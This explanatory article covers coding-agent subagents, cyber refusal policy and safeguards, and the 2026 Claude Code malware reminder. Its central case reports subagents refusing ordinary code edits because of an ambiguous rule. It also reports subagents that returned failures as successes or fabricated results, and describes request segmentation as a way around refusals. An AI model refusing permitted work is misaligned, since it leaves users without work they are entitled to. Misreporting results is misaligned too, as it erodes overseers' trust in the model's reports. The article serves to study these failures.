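# Subagents in coding and security work, and how AI models answer requests for exploit development

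## What subagents, exploits and refusals are

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop, with tools for reading files, running commands and acting on the results. Programmers use coding agents to write and repair software. Many of these agents can hand parts of a job to other model instances, called subagents. Security teams use the same systems to look for flaws in their own software, and attackers do much of the same work on other people's software. When a user asks an agent to reproduce a software flaw, or to write code that takes advantage of one, the answer may help someone repair a program or break into it. The companies that supply the models have to decide which of these requests to answer, often knowing nothing about the user beyond what they have typed.

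### Agents, harnesses and subagents

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its instructions, tools and permissions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are both harnesses. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop. The harness builds a prompt from its own instructions, a list of tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to run a command. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call. One user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and all of the text has to fit into the context window, the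 amount of text a model instance can take in at one time.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add a delivery date to the order page of a web shop. The agent needs to find out how the shop's existing code formats dates, which may mean opening thirty files to find the one that matters. The agent that holds the conversation (the parent agent) can start a subagent to answer just that question. The subagent searches in its own context window and reports the name and location of the right function, so the other twenty-nine files never enter the parent's context. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives this kind of search as a typical use. But a subagent starts without the history of the conversation, so if the user explained earlier why the work is legitimate, the parent has to pass that explanation on for the subagent to have it.

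### One flaw, from analysis to patch

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists some twenty definitions of *vulnerability*, most of which describe a weakness in a system that someone could exploit or trigger.

A photo viewer might open files whose first few bytes give the length of the picture data that follows. The parser, the part of the program that reads the file, relies on that number without checking it. If the number is 5,000 bytes but the file contains only 50 bytes of picture data, the parser runs past the end of the data and the viewer crashes. Most people who encounter this flaw probably do so through a broken download.

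The first step is security analysis, in which a person or an agent reads the parser's code, finds the missing check and explains what kind of error it is and which part of the program it affects. A proof of concept, or PoC, is a minimal input or procedure showing that the flaw is real and that someone can trigger it. Here it would be one small malformed file and a note that opening it crashes the viewer. An exploit uses the flaw to get an unauthorized result, such as running commands or reading private data. For the photo viewer, it would be a picture file that makes the program carry out instructions chosen by the file's creator. Many flaws never become exploits, and getting from a crash to control of the program can take a lot of work. Finally, the patch is a line or two of code that compares the length the file declares with its real length and rejects the file if they differ.

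*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinctions with a real flaw in PHP, a programming language common on web servers. An analysis of the flaw explains how poor error handling in one function can make the program write outside the memory it should use. A PoC crashes PHP. A public exploit lets its user run commands on the server remotely. The paper also notes that public repositories use "PoC" and "exploit" inconsistently, so a user who asks for a PoC may want either.

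A defender may need every one of these. Analysis finds the cause of a flaw, which a defender must know to repair it. The PoC confirms that the reported flaw is real. It also tests the repair, since the old version should crash on the malformed file and the new version should reject it cleanly. Saebo and colleagues check submitted PoCs in much this way, by replaying the file against a vulnerable and a patched copy of the program. A file that crashes both copies has probably hit some other bug.

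The defender's case is more open to dispute for the exploit than for any other step, but there are ordinary reasons to want one. A team with several hundred open reports can use exploits to tell a flaw that only crashes a photo viewer, which can wait for the next release, from one that lets an attacker take over the computer with a picture. An exploit also shows whether the machine's other protections would have stopped the attack.

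Some defenders also attack systems as part of their job. In a penetration test, they attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. According to one definition in NIST's *penetration testing* entry, these tests often involve real attacks on real systems and data, using the tools that actual attackers use. Saebo and colleagues hold that any safety-aligned model should refuse to write exploits, but Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists exploit development among the things that approved testing teams may do with its models. Both positions can be reasonable if the first is about strangers and the second is about people whose credentials the company has checked. In that case, the answer depends on who is asking, which the request itself doesn't show.

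### Why the words of a request do not settle its purpose

A dual-use request is one whose correct answer would help both defenders and attackers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page calls cyber capabilities "inherently dual-use" and gives penetration testing, vulnerability research and malware analysis as examples. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user might want to fix the vulnerabilities or exploit them, and the word "my" doesn't prove that the code is theirs.

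Deciding which requests to refuse is hard partly because the developer of a photo viewer and a thief can both write "make a file that crashes this parser". Any rule based only on the wording must give them the same answer. At best, it can reflect an estimate of who usually sends such a request and how much an answer would help each of them.

Adding a role to a request does not help much to establish the user's intent. A request's framing is what it says about the user's job, purpose or permission, as distinct from the task itself, and anyone can type it. A penetration tester's permission is in a contract outside the conversation. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, conclude that intent "cannot be reliably deduced in general" from the request alone. A declared wish to do harm is still fairly good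 evidence, since few people would invent one, and Anthropic's programme prohibits requests with stated malicious intent even for approved users. A declared good purpose is much weaker evidence because legitimate and malicious users both have a reason to declare it.

A user can also divide a harmful job into pieces that each look ordinary, which Linder and colleagues call request segmentation. Even a perfect judge of single requests would miss it, because the harmful purpose is visible only when the pieces are seen together. Agents make the problem harder because a parent agent also divides honest jobs into pieces like these. A piece without a visible purpose is therefore not in itself suspicious.

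### Four places where a request can be stopped

Decisions people made earlier can stop the work at four points between the user's request and the answer: the model's training, instructions that the harness inserts, a filter run by the provider (the company serving the model), and rules about what each account may do. These points differ mainly in what information is available.

During training, the developer teaches the model to decline some requests; OpenAI gives credential theft as an example. A model refusal is one the model makes in its own answer. The model works from everything in its context window, including files it has opened and the output of its tools, so a refusal can depend on a small detail, such as a configuration file that names somebody else's server. The model has no outside way to verify claims about who employs the user or whether the client gave permission, and a subagent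 may not even receive those claims. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anybody can download and run on their own machines. Training is the only one of the four that comes with such a model, because no provider then handles the user's requests.

The harness can add text that the user never wrote. Anthropic's glossary describes "system reminders", messages that Claude Code inserts during a session, for instance at the start or when a file changes on disk, and that the model reads alongside the user's own messages. Such an instruction works only through the model, which may follow it too little or too broadly. The harness has access to local facts, such as which folder is open and which commands the user has allowed, but the person who wrote the instruction did so in advance, for every session in which the same event would occur, without knowing the particular file or task. The provider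 does not always control this layer. Bolin explains that in Codex, the program on the user's computer determines the tools and most of the instructions, while OpenAI's server controls the system message, which carries the most weight.

A provider filter is a separate automatic check on the traffic to and from the model. It can block a request or pass it to a weaker model, and Saebo and colleagues count both as refusals. To the user, a block looks quite different from the model declining a request. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton reproduces the error message Claude Code displayed when a filter blocked his request. The message included a link for requesting an adjustment, and the model gave no answer.

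Since Codex resends the conversation with each request, a filter on the server can in principle examine a long stretch of work rather than only the latest sentence. However, like the model, the filter cannot verify who the user is or what they have permission to do. It also cannot detect what the user later does with an answer, or examine parts of a job that went to another company's model. The provider has to deliberately link a parent agent's requests to those of its subagents. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

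Unlike the other three, account-level rules use some knowledge of who is asking. This approach, called verified access, places fewer restrictions on users whose identity or organization the provider has checked. Anthropic's programme asks individuals for photo identification and organizations for their legal name, address and registration number, along with an account of their security work. Approval changes how the filter behaves, and OpenAI likewise says that defenders it has vetted meet fewer classifier-based refusals. Because the provider approves a person or firm before any requests are made, approval does not guard against an employee who later turns dishonest or a test that strays onto a system the client does not own. Anthropic does ask in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. That confirmation is still only the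 user's word, though the user is now identified and has something to lose by lying.

Whatever the source of a refusal, the user may see only that the answer is missing. The source affects how the refusal can be fixed, because a provider can quickly relax a filter for one account, while changing what a model learned in training requires training it again. Anyone who counts refusals therefore needs to record where each one came from.

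### The two errors

A system that refuses some requests can make two kinds of error. It can refuse a request that its policy allows, which is called a false refusal and leaves a defender with an unfixed flaw. It can also help with a request that its policy forbids, which brings an attacker closer to a break-in.

A system's refusal rate doesn't show how many legitimate requests it refuses or how many harmful ones it answers. In an invented example, three systems receive the same 100 requests, 80 legitimate and 20 harmful, and each refuses exactly 20.

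| System | Refused, of 80 legitimate | Refused, of 20 harmful | Harmful requests answered | Refusal rate | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 1.00 |
| B | 16 | 4 | 16 | 20% | 0.00 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20% | −0.25 |

System A makes no mistakes. System B refuses a fifth of everything, as if it drew lots. System C turns away only honest users and helps every attacker. The last column is a measure that Saebo and colleagues define as follows:

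refusal quality = correct compliance rate + correct refusal rate − 1

The correct compliance rate is the share of legitimate requests that the system answers, and the correct refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that it refuses. The score is the sum of these two rates minus 1. System B scores 64/80 + 4/20 − 1 = 0.8 + 0.2 − 1 = 0. A system that answers everything or refuses everything also scores zero, so a score above zero means that the system can, to some extent, tell harmful requests from legitimate ones.

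The measure gives the two rates equal weight, but someone who fears one successful attack more than twenty delayed repairs would weight them differently. It also doesn't account for how common harmful requests are. Suppose a system refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of legitimate ones, for a quality of 0.8. If only 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, it will refuse 9 harmful requests and 99 legitimate ones, so 11 of every 12 requests it refuses will be legitimate.

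All of these figures depend on knowing which requests are harmful. That is easy in an invented table, but with real requests researchers usually can't determine the sender's purpose either. They have to label the task instead, for example by how much work a correct answer would still leave an attacker to do. If two studies set different thresholds for a harmful task, one can count a refusal as an error and the other can count the same refusal as a success.

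## How Claude Code hands work to subagents

In Claude Code, the parent agent chooses most of what a subagent learns about the job. Anthropic changes this part of the product often, and the details below are from November 2026.

### One delegation, step by step

The parent first decides whether to use a subagent. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each type of subagent has a short description, and Claude delegates when a description matches the user's request and the current context. Users can also ask for a subagent by name, but their message still goes to the parent, which writes the subagent's instructions.

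The parent then calls a tool named Agent, which Anthropic called Task before version 2.1.63. The call contains a written prompt and usually the type of subagent to start. For the web shop, the prompt might be "Find the function that formats dates and report its name and file". An ordinary subagent gets nothing else from its parent, so Anthropic advises developers to include in the prompt any file paths, error messages or decisions the subagent will need.

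The harness now starts a new model instance and gives it a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the task) written for its type of subagent, some basic facts such as the working folder, and the parent's prompt. Most subagents also get the project's CLAUDE.md files, which hold programmers' instructions for Claude, and a snapshot of the project's state from Git, the program that tracks versions of the code. The subagent does not get the conversation so far, the files the parent has read, or the notes that Claude keeps between sessions. It also does not get Claude Code's main system prompt, so a rule that appears only there does not reach it.

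Subagents get most of the parent's tools, but the harness withholds a few, including the one for asking the user questions. Since July 2026, subagents have run in the background by default, where they have slightly fewer tools but can still read and edit files, run commands and fetch web pages. Whoever defines a subagent can restrict it further, for example to reading and searching.

Permissions are separate from tools and determine which tool calls need the user's consent. By default, a subagent uses the same permission mode as the main conversation. If the user has told Claude Code to skip permission prompts, the subagent skips them too, even if its own definition sets a stricter mode. When a background subagent needs consent, the prompt appears in the main session with the subagent's name on it. If the user grants permission for the rest of the session, the grant also covers the main conversation.

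Only the user or the permission system can give this consent. A message from another agent never counts, regardless of its content. In July 2026, Anthropic also began stating in background task notifications that no human input had occurred, to stop Claude from acting on approvals no user had given.

The subagent runs the same loop as any other agent until it has a final message, and only that message returns to the parent. Claude Code scans the message first, because the subagent may have read a file or web page containing instructions aimed at the parent. The scan flags text that imitates the harness's messages or mentions permission settings, but it removes nothing and does not judge whether the content is malicious. A header tells the parent that any instructions or claims of approval in the message come from the subagent and do not carry the user's authority. The message is already a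 summary of the subagent's work, and the parent may shorten it again in its answer to the user.

### Built-in types and forks

Claude Code comes with several types of subagent. Explore searches and reads code. Plan does similar research when the user has asked for a plan before any edits. The general-purpose type is for jobs that need both research and changes, and it can use every tool available to subagents.

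Other subagents start fresh, but a fork starts with a copy of the whole conversation and the parent's system prompt, tools and model. It then works separately until it returns its result. Anthropic recommends a fork when any other subagent would need too much background to be useful. By November 2026, Claude could start forks on its own by default.

| Type | Sees the conversation | Gets the project's CLAUDE.md at the start | Can edit files |
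|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | No | No | No |
| Plan | No | No | No |
| General-purpose | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fork | Yes | Yes, with the conversation | If the parent can |

The Explore and Plan subagents run without the project instructions to keep research quick and cheap. This probably makes no difference when the task is to find a date function, but it matters more if the instructions contain something the subagent needs to judge the task, such as a statement that the folder holds malware samples for analysis.

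A subagent may also run on a different model from its parent. Users can assign it a cheaper model, and with some kinds of account, Explore runs on Opus when the main conversation runs on Fable, another of Anthropic's models. Training can lead two models to refuse different requests, so a subagent may refuse a request that its parent would have answered, even when both have the same information.

### What delegation saves and what it costs

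Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session in which the user asks Claude to research how a program handles session timeouts, using a subagent, and then fix the problem. It measures text in tokens, the short pieces (often a word or part of one) that a model processes. The subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result, so the main conversation takes in less text than if Claude had read the files there. Anthropic marks the figures as illustrative.

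The subagent's window holds 3,790 tokens before it opens any file: 900 of system prompt, 1,800 of project instructions, 970 for tools and skills, and 120 for the task. The files bring the total to 9,890. The parent uses 80 tokens to start the subagent and receives a 420-token result. If the parent had read the files itself, they would have added 6,100 tokens to its window.

| Tokens added | Parent reads the files | Subagent reads the files |
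|---|---|---|
| To the parent's window | 6,100 | 500 |
| To the subagent's window | 0 | 9,890 |
| Total | 6,100 | 10,390 |

Delegation keeps 5,600 tokens out of the parent's window but adds 4,290 to the total (about 70%). The number of added tokens is mostly fixed, so delegation would add only about 7% with 60,000 tokens of files, but with a single file of 1,000 tokens the total would be more than five times as large as without delegation. This fits Anthropic's advice to use the main conversation for quick, targeted changes and subagents for work that produces a lot of output.

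These totals count each token once, but a harness resends the conversation at every tool call, so files in the parent's window keep costing money for as long as the session lasts. However, providers charge much less for text they have stored from an earlier call. In November 2026, Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens for its Fable 5.2 model and $0.20 per million for stored ones. At those prices, 5,600 extra tokens in the parent's window cost about a tenth of a cent per call, while the 4,290 extra tokens from delegating cost about 3.4 cents once. Delegation would therefore pay for itself after about thirty more calls. This estimate counts all the tokens from delegating at the input price and ignores the subagent's own repeated calls. For a job this size, the better reason to delegate is probably that it leaves more room in the parent's window.

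The harm from lost background is harder to estimate. The parent may have learned early on that one folder contains only old code. Unless it mentions this in the prompt, the subagent may search that folder again or, worse, report a function from it. The parent can leave out such a detail without noticing because it writes the prompt before it knows what the subagent will find.

A short report can also hide errors. If a subagent reports that no other file contains code for formatting dates, that sentence does not show the parent whether the subagent searched the whole project or only half of it. The user normally sees a notice that a subagent is working and then its result. Claude Code saves a transcript for 30 days by default, but someone has to open it to see what the subagent did.

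Some of these errors came from the harness. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.199*, a copy of Anthropic's release notes from July 2026, lists fixes for subagents that failed silently after a server error and for subagents that reported an error, such as a used-up quota, as a successful result. Two weeks later, Anthropic changed how Claude reports on background agents so that it waits for the real completion "instead of fabricating results". Claude Code now also marks a report as partial when the subagent runs out of turns. These fixes help when a subagent stops early, but a report from one that finished and misread the code still looks the same as a correct report.

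One remedy is to have a separate agent check the result. In the Claude Security plugin, which Anthropic (2026) released in July, agents map a program's structure, look for vulnerabilities and independently review every finding before the report goes to the user. This review uses more tokens, but a false report can waste a programmer's afternoon.

### Whether subagents can start subagents

As of 23 November 2026, subagents can start their own subagents by default, up to three levels below the main conversation. Older accounts differ because Anthropic changed the default at least three times that year. In May, Claude Code withheld the Agent tool from subagents by default to prevent endless delegation. Anthropic announced in its 10 June release notes, *v2.1.172*, that subagents could start their own, up to five levels deep. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) reported in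 July that Anthropic had turned nesting off again by default but left a setting to restore it. Anthropic introduced the three-level default later.

Nesting is useful when parts of a job can themselves be divided, such as a code review in which the reviewer starts one subagent to verify each finding. At the depth limit, Claude Code withholds the Agent tool, so a subagent there has to do its task itself. Without a limit, agents could keep passing a job down. In July, Anthropic reported that it had made subagents less likely to hand their entire task to another subagent, which would repeat the start-up work without dividing the task.

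Claude Code also stops Claude from starting another subagent while 20 are running. Users can change this number, and there is no cap on the total over a session. Developers can add a spending limit. Anthropic notes that these limits matter most with Opus 5, which delegates more readily than earlier models. Claude Code's standard system prompt includes an instruction for Opus 5 not to use the Agent tool unless asked. The model may not follow this instruction, whereas the harness enforces the numerical limits.

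OpenAI's Codex can nest subagents too. According to Kno2gether, an unofficial guide, one configuration setting controls the depth.

### An authorized security review

Suppose a company hires a penetration tester to check its photo-sharing site, which uses the faulty parser from the photo viewer. The contract allows tests on a copy of the site but not on the live one. The tester explains this to Claude Code and asks it to confirm that a malformed picture crashes the parser.

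The parent might first start an Explore subagent with the prompt "Find where the image parser uses the declared length". This prompt doesn't mention the contract, but it doesn't need to, since the task is ordinary code reading. The parent might then start a general-purpose subagent with the prompt "Make an image file that crashes this parser and try it on the site". This prompt leaves out the tester's role, the client's permission and the limit to the test copy, so it reads much like a request from an attacker.

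The subagent could refuse, which would be a false refusal if the provider's policy allows the test. It could also comply and send the file to the live site, because that is the address in the project's configuration. The second mistake is worse for the tester, who would have broken the contract even though their own instructions contained no mistake. Both mistakes would result from the same details missing from the parent's prompt. This is an inference from what Claude Code puts into a subagent's context window, not an experimental result, and it doesn't show how often a parent would omit such details.

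The simplest fix is for the parent to write the permission and its limits into the subagent's prompt, which the tester can ask it to do. Nesting makes this less reliable because every parent in the chain has to copy the statement. If each one did so nine times in ten, a subagent in the third layer would receive it about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

If the tester writes the scope into CLAUDE.md, the harness loads it for every general-purpose subagent, even if the parent agent omits it from the prompt. The harness doesn't load the file for Explore or Plan. The tester can also put the scope in a custom subagent's system prompt, or have Claude use a fork, which has the original explanation in its context window. None of these methods makes the permission easier to verify, and a sentence in CLAUDE.md stays there after the contract ends.

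Anthropic points out that most project rules don't need to reach a subagent, because the parent still has them when it reads the result. The parent can apply a rule about code style then, but this is too late for rules about permission and scope, because the subagent has already refused or contacted the live site.

The tester can enforce part of the scope without relying on instructions to the subagent. Claude Code lets users block particular commands or run a small script that checks each tool call before it happens, and both apply inside subagents. A script that blocks connections to the live site works even if the subagent was never told about the contract, provided the script recognizes every way of reaching that address. But these controls don't give the subagent the reason the task is legitimate, so they help keep it in scope but do little to prevent refusals.

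The parent sees only what the subagent reports. "I was unable to produce the file" might mean that the subagent refused or that it tried and failed. If the parent suspects a refusal, it can send the general-purpose subagent a message with the missing background, and the subagent continues with its earlier work still in its context window. The tester can also open the subagent's transcript and type the explanation there.

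The parent can more easily recognize a block by the provider's filter, because the harness sends it a message explaining what happened. On 6 November 2026, Anthropic changed this message in Claude Code so that it no longer tells the parent to do the subagent's work itself. It now tells the parent to retry with a narrower prompt or inform the user. Informing the user seems better for a penetration test, since a narrower prompt may leave out the details that would make the job look legitimate.

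Security tools increasingly divide their work among subagents. The Claude Security plugin does this on source code, and ARTEMIS does it on live networks, with subagents working under a supervisor. Subagents can have trouble with added instructions as well as missing ones. For example, a malware reminder inserted by Claude Code once led subagents to refuse ordinary edits.

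## The Claude Code malware reminder that made subagents refuse ordinary edits

In April 2026, a programmer used Claude Code to restructure parts of an open-source project written in the programming language Rust. Five subagents worked on it in parallel. Two finished the work, while the other three read files and then declined to write any code. One of those three returned a detailed plan of the changes instead. The programmer reported the refusals as issue 49363 in Anthropic's GitHub bug tracker for Claude Code. *When Your Coding Agent Refuses to Edit Your Own Code* (Pico, 2026) retells the report and traces the refusals to a reminder about malware that Claude Code attached to the result of every file read and text search.

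### A ban without a condition

Malware is software written to do harm, such as a program that steals passwords. The reminder instructed Claude to consider whether each file it read was malware. Claude could analyse malware and describe what it does, but the reminder added that "you MUST refuse to improve or augment the code". Anthropic presumably wanted Claude to explain malware without helping anyone improve it.

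The reminder's last sentence has no "if", so "the code" could mean either malware the model has just identified or whatever file it has just read. For a real virus, both readings lead to the same refusal. For the photo viewer's parser, Claude can add the missing length check under the first reading but can only describe the flaw under the second. Anthropic can't have meant the second, because an agent normally reads a file before editing it and would then hardly ever be able to write code. But the model has to infer this from what it knows about its job, because the reminder doesn't make it clear.

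The blog post *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* quotes a different version, which warns that the file may contain malware and asks the model to alert the user if it does. This version ends with the same unconditional ban. Anthropic may have used more than one wording, or one of the texts may be inexact, since some users obtained the text by having a subagent recite its context. The post also describes another issue, 53207, in which the model split the reminder into two rules, one to check whether the file is malware and the other not to modify any code.

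According to the same post, one of the refusing subagents in the Rust project told its parent, "Harness-level system reminders take precedence over user instructions in my operational rules." This suggests that the subagent treated the reminder and its task as conflicting orders and ranked the reminder higher, although a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour.

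The problem also appeared outside Claude Code. In *Regression*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a user of Claude Managed Agents described the same reminder on every file read. Claude would examine the file, conclude that it was not malware, and then stop anyway because it thought the reminder forbade any new code. The user's company paid for each of these sessions. Anthropic supplies the harness for Managed Agents, so the company couldn't replace it, though someone running an agent on their own computer might be able to.

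### The earlier issue and its claimed fix

An earlier report, issue 47027, had described the same refusals. According to its closing comment, version 2.1.92 of Claude Code had fixed them. The programmer with the Rust project was using version 2.1.111.

The retellings disagree about when this happened. *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* puts the fix in February, while Pico, writing on 29 April, puts the second report three weeks earlier. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) contradicts both dates, listing version 2.1.92 on 4 April and version 2.1.111 on 16 April. So the refusals returned, or came to light again, within a few weeks of the claimed fix. Both retellings also give the gap as nineteen versions, but Anthropic skipped some numbers, and the changelog lists only eleven releases after 2.1.92 up to and including 2.1.111.

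None of the changelog entries from 4 to 18 April mentions the reminder, so they don't show what Anthropic changed. Pico asserts that the fix addressed the wording. According to the other post, the fix cannot have changed the wording, because the refusals continued. Neither post compares the text before and after version 2.1.92. The fix may have covered only some cases, or a later release may have undone it. The text may also have stayed the same while a new model responded to it differently.

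Anthropic released the new model, Opus 4.7, on 16 April, the same day as version 2.1.111. *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* argues that the change of model was the main cause. Anthropic had announced that Opus 4.7 followed instructions more literally and would not silently apply an instruction about one item to another. According to the post, earlier models read the reminder as if it included the missing condition "if it is malware", but Opus 4.7 did not. The post acknowledges that Anthropic had not confirmed this.

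Several other reports from around that time point to the model as the cause. The forum user decide1000, in *Claude Code Opus 4.7 keeps checking on malware*, saw a line such as "Own bug file — not malware" at the start of every task. cfcf14, who works at a financial services company, wrote that it had temporarily blocked Opus 4.7 in its programming software, partly because the model spent so much of its budget considering whether ordinary tasks involved malware. Bolt, a separate coding product, posted an incident notice about Opus 4.7 commenting on whether harmless code was malicious and sometimes failing to finish. Bolt advised its customers to switch to Opus 4.6 or Sonnet until it had a fix, which suggests that those models did not behave in the same way.

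But the new model can't be the whole explanation. If version 2.1.92 fixed anything, the refusals began before 4 April, when Opus 4.7 was not yet available. Someone who replied to cfcf14 also reported seeing the behaviour in Opus 4.6, and said that Anthropic's Boris Cherny had been surprised to hear of it. Other users blamed old versions of Claude Code whose prompts did not suit Opus 4.7, and told decide1000, who had version 2.1.98, to update. Updating may have helped some people, but the programmer with the Rust project already had version 2.1.111.

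Some of the complaints probably had nothing to do with the reminder. Opus 4.7 refused to help the user decide1000 with a web page parser on the grounds that the parser bypassed security measures. That is an objection to the task itself and could come from training. *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* also cites a user whose authorized search for security flaws worked on 15 April but failed on 17 April with the same older model. That user blamed new safeguards Anthropic introduced alongside Opus 4.7. The refusals that month therefore probably had at least three causes: the reminder, training and the new safeguards.

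Anthropic did not name the reminder when it explained that spring's complaints about Claude Code. It listed three causes: a lower default effort level for the model, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier thinking, and an instruction to write less. Anthropic added the instruction on 16 April and withdrew it four days later, after finding that it made Claude worse at coding when combined with other prompt changes. Like the reminder, this short instruction affected work it was not about, but in this case Anthropic confirmed the effect. According to Pico, issue 49363 was still open on 29 April.

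### Why a subagent may be more exposed

Pico argues that the parent agent interprets the reminder charitably and subagents do not, because they have less context and tighter safety rules. The post contains no evidence of tighter rules, but the point about context is plausible given how Claude Code starts a subagent.

A parent in a long session has usually seen the user ask for edits and may already have made a dozen without anyone objecting, which is good evidence that the ban does not cover ordinary files. A new subagent doesn't have this history. It receives its task once but gets the reminder with every file, so the reminder makes up a growing share of its instructions.

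A subagent may also lack guidance on how to treat a reminder. *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, a copy of the main prompt from early 2026, explains that tags in tool results contain information from the system, but subagents do not receive that prompt. If their own prompts had no similar explanation in April, they had to decide for themselves how much authority the reminder carried. They also can't ask the user what it means, so a subagent that sees a conflict must either continue on its own judgement or stop and report.

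All of this is inference. None of the reports compares a parent and a subagent on the same job, and the refusals were not limited to subagents. A proper test would repeat one harmless edit many times in a parent and in a subagent, each with and without the reminder. If the reminder raised the refusal rate much more in the subagent, that would support the explanation.

The three refusals in five runs do not give a useful refusal rate either. Even if the runs were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval would extend from about 15% to 95%. The sample is also biased, because people file bug reports when something goes wrong. *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* calls the refusals deterministic and says they depend on which files a subagent reads and how long its conversation is. Five runs can't show this, since a model may respond differently to the same prompt on another run.

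### What the reminder cost and how to replace it

The same post cites a user who recorded 10,040 of these reminders over 32 days, none of them attached to malware. It puts the waste at about 5.3 million tokens a month, or $133. That is roughly 530 tokens per reminder, but the version quoted in the post has fewer than fifty words and would normally take well under 100 tokens. The total may include other text, or count the same reminder again each time the harness resent the conversation. The absence of malware is unsurprising in one developer's ordinary work. It shows the reminder was no use to this user, but it doesn't show how often the reminder stopped someone who was writing malware.

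The most obvious fix is to put the condition first. *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* proposes an instruction to refuse if the file appears to be malware and otherwise to proceed normally. This would remove the ambiguity with almost no downside. But the model would still have to recognize malware, and some legitimate work looks suspicious. One commenter in the Hacker News thread wanted Claude Code to write tests containing mild exploits, to check that a program resists them. A test for the repaired photo viewer might include a malformed picture for this purpose, which a cautious model could mistake for the start of an attack.

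Another commenter in the thread suggested running the malware check and then, if the file is harmless, returning the conversation to the point before the check. A small separate model could also check the file. Either method would keep the reminder out of the main context window after a harmless result, so it couldn't block the next edit. Both would still use tokens on each check and could misjudge a file.

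A third user told Claude that the code was not malware, and Claude then stopped checking those files. This is a single anecdote, and a malware author could tell Claude the same thing.

Pico argues that rewording the reminder would not be a lasting fix, because the next safety instruction or model update could cause the same problem. Pico proposes giving every subagent a signed token that identifies the user who started it and the project it is working on, so that the safety system can skip the malware warning for known users and projects. Pico's company is building such tokens, so it has a stake in the proposal. The proposal could work if the harness used the token to decide whether to insert the reminder. It would help less if the model still received the same ambiguous sentence. The token also would not show that the files are harmless.

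### Standing instructions on security work

Besides the malware reminder, Claude Code gave the model a more general instruction about security in its main prompt. Anthropic's wording is known partly from copies that users extracted from the program, and these suggest that the general instruction became less strict at some point.

*Claude Code System Instructions*, a copy of what appears to be an early version, has a rule against writing or explaining code "that may be used maliciously" and another against working on files that seem related to malware. The first could rule out even analyzing the photo viewer's flaw, since an attacker might use the explanation. The second would prevent Claude Code from helping a defender who wants to know what a virus found on a company computer does. The later reminder explicitly allowed malware analysis.

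The version in *Claude Code System Prompt*, captured on 9 December 2025, divides security work into three groups:

| Kind of work | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| Authorized security testing, defensive security, security contests, education | Assist |
| Destructive techniques, attacks that overload a service, mass targeting, compromise of the software supply chain, evasion of detection for malicious purposes | Refuse |
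| Dual-use tools, including exploit development, credential testing and software for controlling computers after a break-in | Require clear authorization context |

For the third group, the prompt gives examples of suitable context, such as a penetration test or a security contest. Under this instruction, Claude Code could write an exploit for the photo viewer if the tester explained the contract with the client. In practice, "authorization context" means text in the context window, such as the user's explanation or a CLAUDE.md file, so the instruction relies on how the work is described. It may still stop some careless requests, and it makes the model less likely to refuse a tester who has explained the job.

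This instruction is in the main prompt, so subagents may work without it. If a subagent's own prompt doesn't repeat it, the subagent lacks the rule to take an explanation of the job into account and the list of things to refuse. It could therefore refuse too much or too little.

The December wording may no longer be in use. Claude Marketplaces reports that when Anthropic launched Opus 5, it disclosed removing roughly 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for the Claude 5 generation of models. That cut did not necessarily affect the malware reminder, which came with tool results rather than in the system prompt.

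Anthropic's published rules are clearer about everyday security work than the reminder was. *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, a help page from autumn 2026, states that all users can have Anthropic's generally available models review code for security, look for vulnerabilities in their own source code and patch known issues. That list covers adding the length check to the photo viewer's parser, so a subagent that refused to make the repair because of the reminder would be making a false refusal by Anthropic's own standard.

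## ARTEMIS: a supervisor and its subagents test a live network

ARTEMIS is a penetration-testing harness in which a supervisor agent hands work to subagents and a separate module checks their findings. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) reports a test of ARTEMIS, ten security professionals and six other agent set-ups on a university's live network, with the university's permission. A version of ARTEMIS whose subagents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4 came second. Claude Code, running the same model, refused the task.

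### Earlier teams of agents

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) built an earlier security system with several agents, described in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. A planner explores a website and decides what kinds of flaw to look for. A team manager then picks from six agents prepared in advance, most of them specialists in one kind of flaw. A single agent that had tried one kind of attack often had trouble going back to try another. In the team, the manager decides whether to try another kind.

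The test used 14 real web flaws published after the GPT-4 model's training cutoff. They were "zero-day" only in that nobody had told the agents about them. The team exploited 42% of the flaws in at least one of five attempts, and 18% of single attempts succeeded. A lone GPT-4 agent's success rate was about half the team's over five attempts and less than a quarter of it on single attempts. When Zhu and colleagues removed the planner and manager and chose specialists at random, the team's single-attempt rate fell to a thirteenth of its original value. These differences are large, but the sample is small and the experiment did not hold the budget equal between the team and the lone agent.

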